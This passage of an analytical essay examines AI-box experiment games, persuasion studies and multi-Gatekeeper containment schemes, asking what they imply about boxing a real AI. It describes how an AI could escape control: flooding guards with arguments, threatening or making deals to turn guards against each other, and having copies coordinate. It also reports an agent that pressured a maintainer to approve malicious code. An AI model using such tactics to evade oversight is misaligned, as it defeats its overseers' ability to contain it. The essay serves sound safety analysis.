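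Most of them also knew the arguments about AI risk. One of Tuxedage's readers thought this made LessWrong users unusually easy to beat. He said the AI player picks out the most frightening possibilities on one side of the argument, and the Gatekeeper multiplies each by its probability, adds them up and opens the box. Someone with no training in such calculations, he thought, would ignore the argument. Another reader replied that ordinary people have other weak points, such as the belief that it is wrong to imprison an innocent being.

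pinkgothic's win supports that reply, because the winning argument was about cruelty and needed no theory of AI risk. So does the series of games usually credited to Justin Corwin. The reader who half-remembered it thought that the Gatekeepers had probably all come from outside the LessWrong community, and nearly all of them released the AI. If that memory is right, familiarity with the subject isn't necessary for losing.

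### What the players expected

Tuxedage asked his Gatekeepers for probabilities before and after the game, and pinkgothic used many of the same questions. Here, "Oracle AI" means a real AI that is far more capable than the human playing it.

| Gatekeeper | Result | AI player's chance, according to the Gatekeeper beforehand | AI player's own estimate | Oracle AI's chance against this Gatekeeper, before and after | Same AI player's chance against an average person, after |
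|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLogic | Released the AI | 1%, then 10% after hearing about earlier games | Not given | 30%, then 99–100% | 90% |
| Alexei | Kept it in | 2% | 90% | 99%, then over 99.9% | 80% |
| First anonymous Gatekeeper | Kept it in | Under 1% | 85% | 50%, then over 80% | 90% |
| Tarwedge (pinkgothic's game) | Released the AI | 0% | Expected to lose; gave no figure | 25%, then 90% | 75% |

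Tuxedage was badly overconfident in September. If his estimates of his chances of winning, 90% and 85%, had been right, he would have lost both games only about 1.5% of the time. However, he gave the 90% estimate before he agreed to Alexei's amendment. The two Gatekeepers who released the AI were also overconfident, and one of them, Tarwedge, had put the chance of releasing it at 0%.

Another problem is that Alexei, with his 99%, already expected to lose to a transhuman AI, while Yudkowsky wanted to play people who thought they could resist one. Tuxedage himself wrote that he had played Gatekeepers who believed they could lose to such an AI, so he wasn't sure he had changed anything.

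The later estimates are opinions about games that nobody played. When Alexei and the anonymous Gatekeeper gave Tuxedage an 80% or 90% chance against an average person, he had won one of his four games as the AI. Another answer suggests that losing affected people's judgement more broadly. SoundLogic raised his estimate that someone would build a human-level AI this century from 40% to 60%, because he felt he now understood how Yudkowsky thinks and rated his chances of success more highly. Tarwedge went from 30% to 50%. The two Gatekeepers who won didn't change their estimates. Four people are a very small sample, but a chat game has almost no bearing on whether someone will build a human-level AI, and the 20-point rises seem to reflect awe more than inference.

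After his September losses, Tuxedage also worried that he might have won by luck and impressed his Gatekeepers through "post-purchase rationalization", people's tendency to persuade themselves that something was good because they paid for it. SoundLogic, Alexei and the anonymous Gatekeeper had all paid, and all three said the game was worth the money. Alexei and the anonymous Gatekeeper also said they had nearly lost, but nobody can check that without the logs.

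Payment can't be the whole explanation. MixedNuts played for bragging rights and still found the game emotionally wrecking, and datawitch, who had no money at stake, came away exhausted and called Ra scary. They may have had another reason to praise their opponents, since a strong opponent makes a win more impressive and a loss less embarrassing. But MixedNuts also admitted that he had prepared for the wrong kind of contest, and SoundLogic admitted that he no longer endorsed his decision. These admissions are better evidence than the compliments because they don't flatter the men who made them.

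## What do the games say about boxing a real AI?

The usual argument from the games to real AI has two premises: that a human playing the AI sometimes persuades a Gatekeeper who was confident he would refuse, and that a superintelligent AI would be more persuasive than any human. If both are true, relying on one person with the power to release such an AI is not a safe way to contain it.

That conclusion covers only a box with a single guard who talks freely with the AI and can let it out himself, so it doesn't show that AI boxing can't work. One LessWrong commenter called the game a bit of a straw man, because unrestricted conversation with a human would be an obvious weak link in any serious box. Another defended it as an existence proof against people who claim that no level of social skill could get an AI out. The game matters less to anyone who never believed that claim.

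pinkgothic's published log makes it fairly safe to say that humans sometimes win. It is harder to know whether Gatekeepers give in for reasons that would also move a real guard.

### How guarding an AI differs from the game

The standard objection to the game, and a good one, is that a Gatekeeper loses nothing real by releasing the AI. But he loses nothing real by refusing either, since nobody dies if he turns down the AI's offer of a cure for cancer. One reader of Tuxedage's September report thought that arguments from enormous benefits and harms might work on him in reality, but couldn't imagine them working in a game, where both were fictional. A real guard would have far more reason both to fear the AI and to want what it offered, and the games can't show which would influence him more.

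Tuxedage could also ask other people about SoundLogic, whereas a boxed AI would know only what its keepers let it know. His readers disagreed about how much this limit would hamper an AI. One argued that a guard's typed messages contain little that an AI could exploit, and the keepers could filter out the guard's habits of speech and add false details. Another expected a superintelligent AI to manage without personal details, because its best techniques would work on almost any trained person. Tuxedage told future AI players that he didn't believe in an easy, universal trigger for controlling people, only in difficult ones that vary from person to person. But he was drawing on his experience as a human player, and a superintelligent AI might find triggers that he couldn't.

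The rules also keep the Gatekeeper at the keyboard. A critic of the game pointed out that an AI player can win by abusing the Gatekeeper until he no longer wants to stay, or by giving him many arguments he can't check without time and outside help. A real guard could close the window and show the argument to a colleague. His employers could also train him. One reader suggested making guards play the AI a few times first and borrowing techniques from soldiers' training in resisting torture, though he thought the job would still be dangerous.

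Other differences make the game harder for the AI player, such as having only a human's ability and limited time. datawitch thought that AI players' wins despite these handicaps were weak evidence that a superintelligent AI could also get out, but didn't claim that the differences cancel out. datawitch had been certain before playing that a superintelligent AI could get out, and thought that even winning as gatekeeper would have been little evidence of being able to hold out against a real one.

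### Are machines more persuasive than people?

In 2013 the idea that a superintelligent AI would out-persuade any human rested mostly on the assumption that intelligence brings persuasive power. One of Tuxedage's readers proposed a variant of the game in which the player must convince a two-year-old who hates him to eat vegetables. Another reader liked the analogy because the child is far less intelligent than the adult and can still refuse out of pigheadedness. A guard could perhaps do the same if he didn't mind being unreasonable.

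There is now good evidence on how persuasive present-day AI is, though not from AI-box games. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

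The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. The AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and random members of the public by 8.2. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

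Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation, down from 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

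Tuxedage had used a similar method when he put arguments to SoundLogic faster than SoundLogic could consider them. The result therefore suggests that limiting how much the AI may write, and how quickly, would be an easy defence for a real box. But slowing the AI only brought it down to the level of very good human persuaders, and humans playing the AI have won the game.

Moving someone a few points on a policy question is also far short of getting a Gatekeeper to release an AI. The participants had no duty to resist and little to lose by changing their answers, whereas a Gatekeeper knows what the AI wants and has usually resolved to refuse. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half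 months. This fading wouldn't help a guard much, however, because an AI needs to persuade him only for as long as it takes to open the box. SoundLogic stopped endorsing his decision only after he had made it.

### Does a 1% chance matter?

A LessWrong commenter thought the win rate hardly mattered, although Yudkowsky's two losses in five games could seem reassuring. He argued that if an AI has a 1% chance of talking its way out, the box can never be more than 99% secure, however many other safeguards it has, because the AI can talk the guard into switching them off.

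The commenter was arguing with a former Gatekeeper who had let Yudkowsky's AI out and still favoured boxing where it made sense. The former Gatekeeper replied that the total risk also depends on how often the AI gets to try, and that other security measures could prevent attempts and punishment might deter them. A prisoner who faces execution if he fails may not attempt an escape with a 1% chance of success, and designers might build an AI that makes the same choice. The commenter answered that people do attempt such escapes when conditions are bad enough, and mentioned someone who had fled a North Korean prison camp. He wrote that an AI with no better option could take a 1% chance without loving risk. The former Gatekeeper suggested making the alternative to escape fairly good.

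They were partly talking about different quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *q* the chance that the AI makes an attempt on any given occasion. The commenter's 1% is *p*, but the chance of a release on one occasion is *q* × *p*. Over *n* independent occasions, the chance of at least one release is:

1 − (1 − *qp*)^*n*

If an AI has a 1% chance of getting out each time it tries, and it tries on each of a hundred occasions, the chance that it gets out at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If its keepers can get it to try only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 10%, but over a thousand occasions it is back at 63%. Making attempts rarer gives the keepers more time, and how much that helps depends on what they do with it.

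The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that one guard in a hundred can always be persuaded and the rest never can. A hundred attempts on the same randomly chosen guard then have only a 1% chance of succeeding, while one attempt on each of a hundred randomly chosen guards has the 63% chance the formula gives. An AI could also improve its chances by learning from each refusal.

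One of Tuxedage's readers was worried about something like the hundred guards. He was less than 1% confident that humanity would successfully box every transhuman AI it created. Even if the first three stayed in, he expected someone to release the fourth a year later, because its programmers would think it was safe enough to have only one of them watching the terminal at a time.

### More guards, and slower ones

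The LessWrong user Unnamed responded to Tuxedage's September report with a scheme meant to block the tactics that had worked for him. Several Gatekeepers would have to agree before the AI could leave. One would only read the transcripts, and neither the AI nor the first Gatekeeper would know who he was, or possibly even that he existed. Scheduled breaks and a compulsory delay before any release would stop the AI from setting the pace. More readers would each follow one line of argument and could delay the release until satisfied that the Gatekeeper had considered it properly. Others would look for lies and destroy the AI if they found any. Copies of the AI without shared memory would talk to different Gatekeepers, so that the people looking for lies could read all the transcripts.

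Requiring three guards to agree may add little protection if the same arguments tend to persuade all of them. If the AI has an independent 10% chance with each guard, its chance of release is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But an organisation would probably pick guards with similar training and beliefs, so an argument that worked on one would be more likely to work on the others. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of finding an argument that persuades everybody, and otherwise has a separate chance of about 5% with each guard. Any one guard still gives in about 10% of the time, but all three give in about 5% of the time, fifty times the simple estimate.

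The AI could also turn the guards against each other. A reader of Tuxedage's January report imagined it threatening to punish everyone except the guard who set it free, and convincing each guard that one of the others might give in. It might carry out threats from inside the box by making deals with another guard. Unnamed's hidden reader would help here, because the AI couldn't reach that person to make a deal. But nothing would help if one guard had the authority to suspend the whole procedure, because the AI would need to persuade only that guard.

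Unnamed conceded that a superhuman AI would have many advantages over a human player, and some readers thought it would adapt. One expected it to sustain the feeling of a flurry of arguments through any number of breaks. He also thought that separate copies could coordinate without communicating by working out what the others would say. Someone else replied that every obstacle makes deception harder and uses up computing power, which the keepers control. In the comments on the January report, a reader had dismissed extra guards as like adding half an inch to a five-inch fence.

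The games can't settle this, because Tuxedage's known opponents each faced him alone, and Unnamed described a different system. A game in which the AI player had to persuade a committee would test part of it.

Yudkowsky also described a game that would be much harder for the AI player. The Gatekeeper could win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and would have told his friends that he'd do so immediately. The AI player would have time for one sentence. Yudkowsky thought he'd still have a decent chance of winning against someone who believed they could box a superhuman AI, if the stakes were high enough to make him play again. A reader doubted that superintelligence would help with only one sentence, since some messages must be too short to persuade anybody. That seems right, but an AI that can write only one sentence isn't much use. Another commenter observed that as such security measures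 improve, they get closer to not having the unsafe AI at all.

### A precaution or a substitute?

Some replies to Unnamed were about priorities. One reader called gatekeeping a fool's errand and preferred to work on an AI that was provably Friendly, unless the situation was very dire. Others asked why anyone had to choose, since a careful driver still wears a seatbelt. One of them agreed, but worried that people would take the proof less seriously once they knew about the precautions. The harshest reply compared boxing to keeping a bear in the house to eat the food waste, and then discussing what to make its chain from. This comparison assumes that a safe alternative is available. If someone is going to build an AI that isn't known to be safe anyway, boxing it well matters a good deal.

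One reader complained that MIRI and the LessWrong community didn't try to solve the boxing problem, and even wanted to stop other people from thinking about it. He suggested that nobody should act on a proposal until teams of experts who didn't know where it came from understood every part of it. He argued that an AI isn't magical and might have nowhere to hide a trick from such a check. Whether or not he was fair to MIRI, he had a point about the games. Once a human has beaten a lone Gatekeeper, the natural next step is to try a better procedure, but Tuxedage's rule changes mostly made the Gatekeeper's job harder.

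After his September losses, Tuxedage wrote that he could call the games a lesson that boxing is a terrible strategy for an Oracle AI, but that most of his readers already agreed. This was partly why he doubted that he had changed anything.

*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a later LessWrong post, argues for boxing. It imagines robust security software and a physical box that blocks covert signals, such as Morse code sent by varying the speed of a cooling fan. The risk of manipulation would then come mostly from the channels researchers chose to open. The post considers it very likely that the AI will eventually leave the box, but argues that the box is still useful if it holds until researchers have made the AI safe.

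AI companies haven't kept their systems in boxes like the one in the game. datawitch pointed out that OpenAI and Google gave theirs internet access within months of launch. One reader of datawitch's post thought the game still mattered, because people at these companies read what a model writes before they approve the model for contact with the world. He suspected that many of these people overrate their resistance to persuasion.

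Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) and the account in DHInsights suggest that AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026 mostly exploited technical weaknesses. Even a perfect Gatekeeper can't stop an AI that doesn't need his permission. But the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, describes a test in which an agent pressured a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and he refused.

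The maintainer's refusal was real and had real consequences, which is not possible in an AI-box game. But it is a single case, and the maintainer was deciding whether to accept code, not whether to release an AI. AISI warned that in several of the cases it found, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the incident led security specialists to warn against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.
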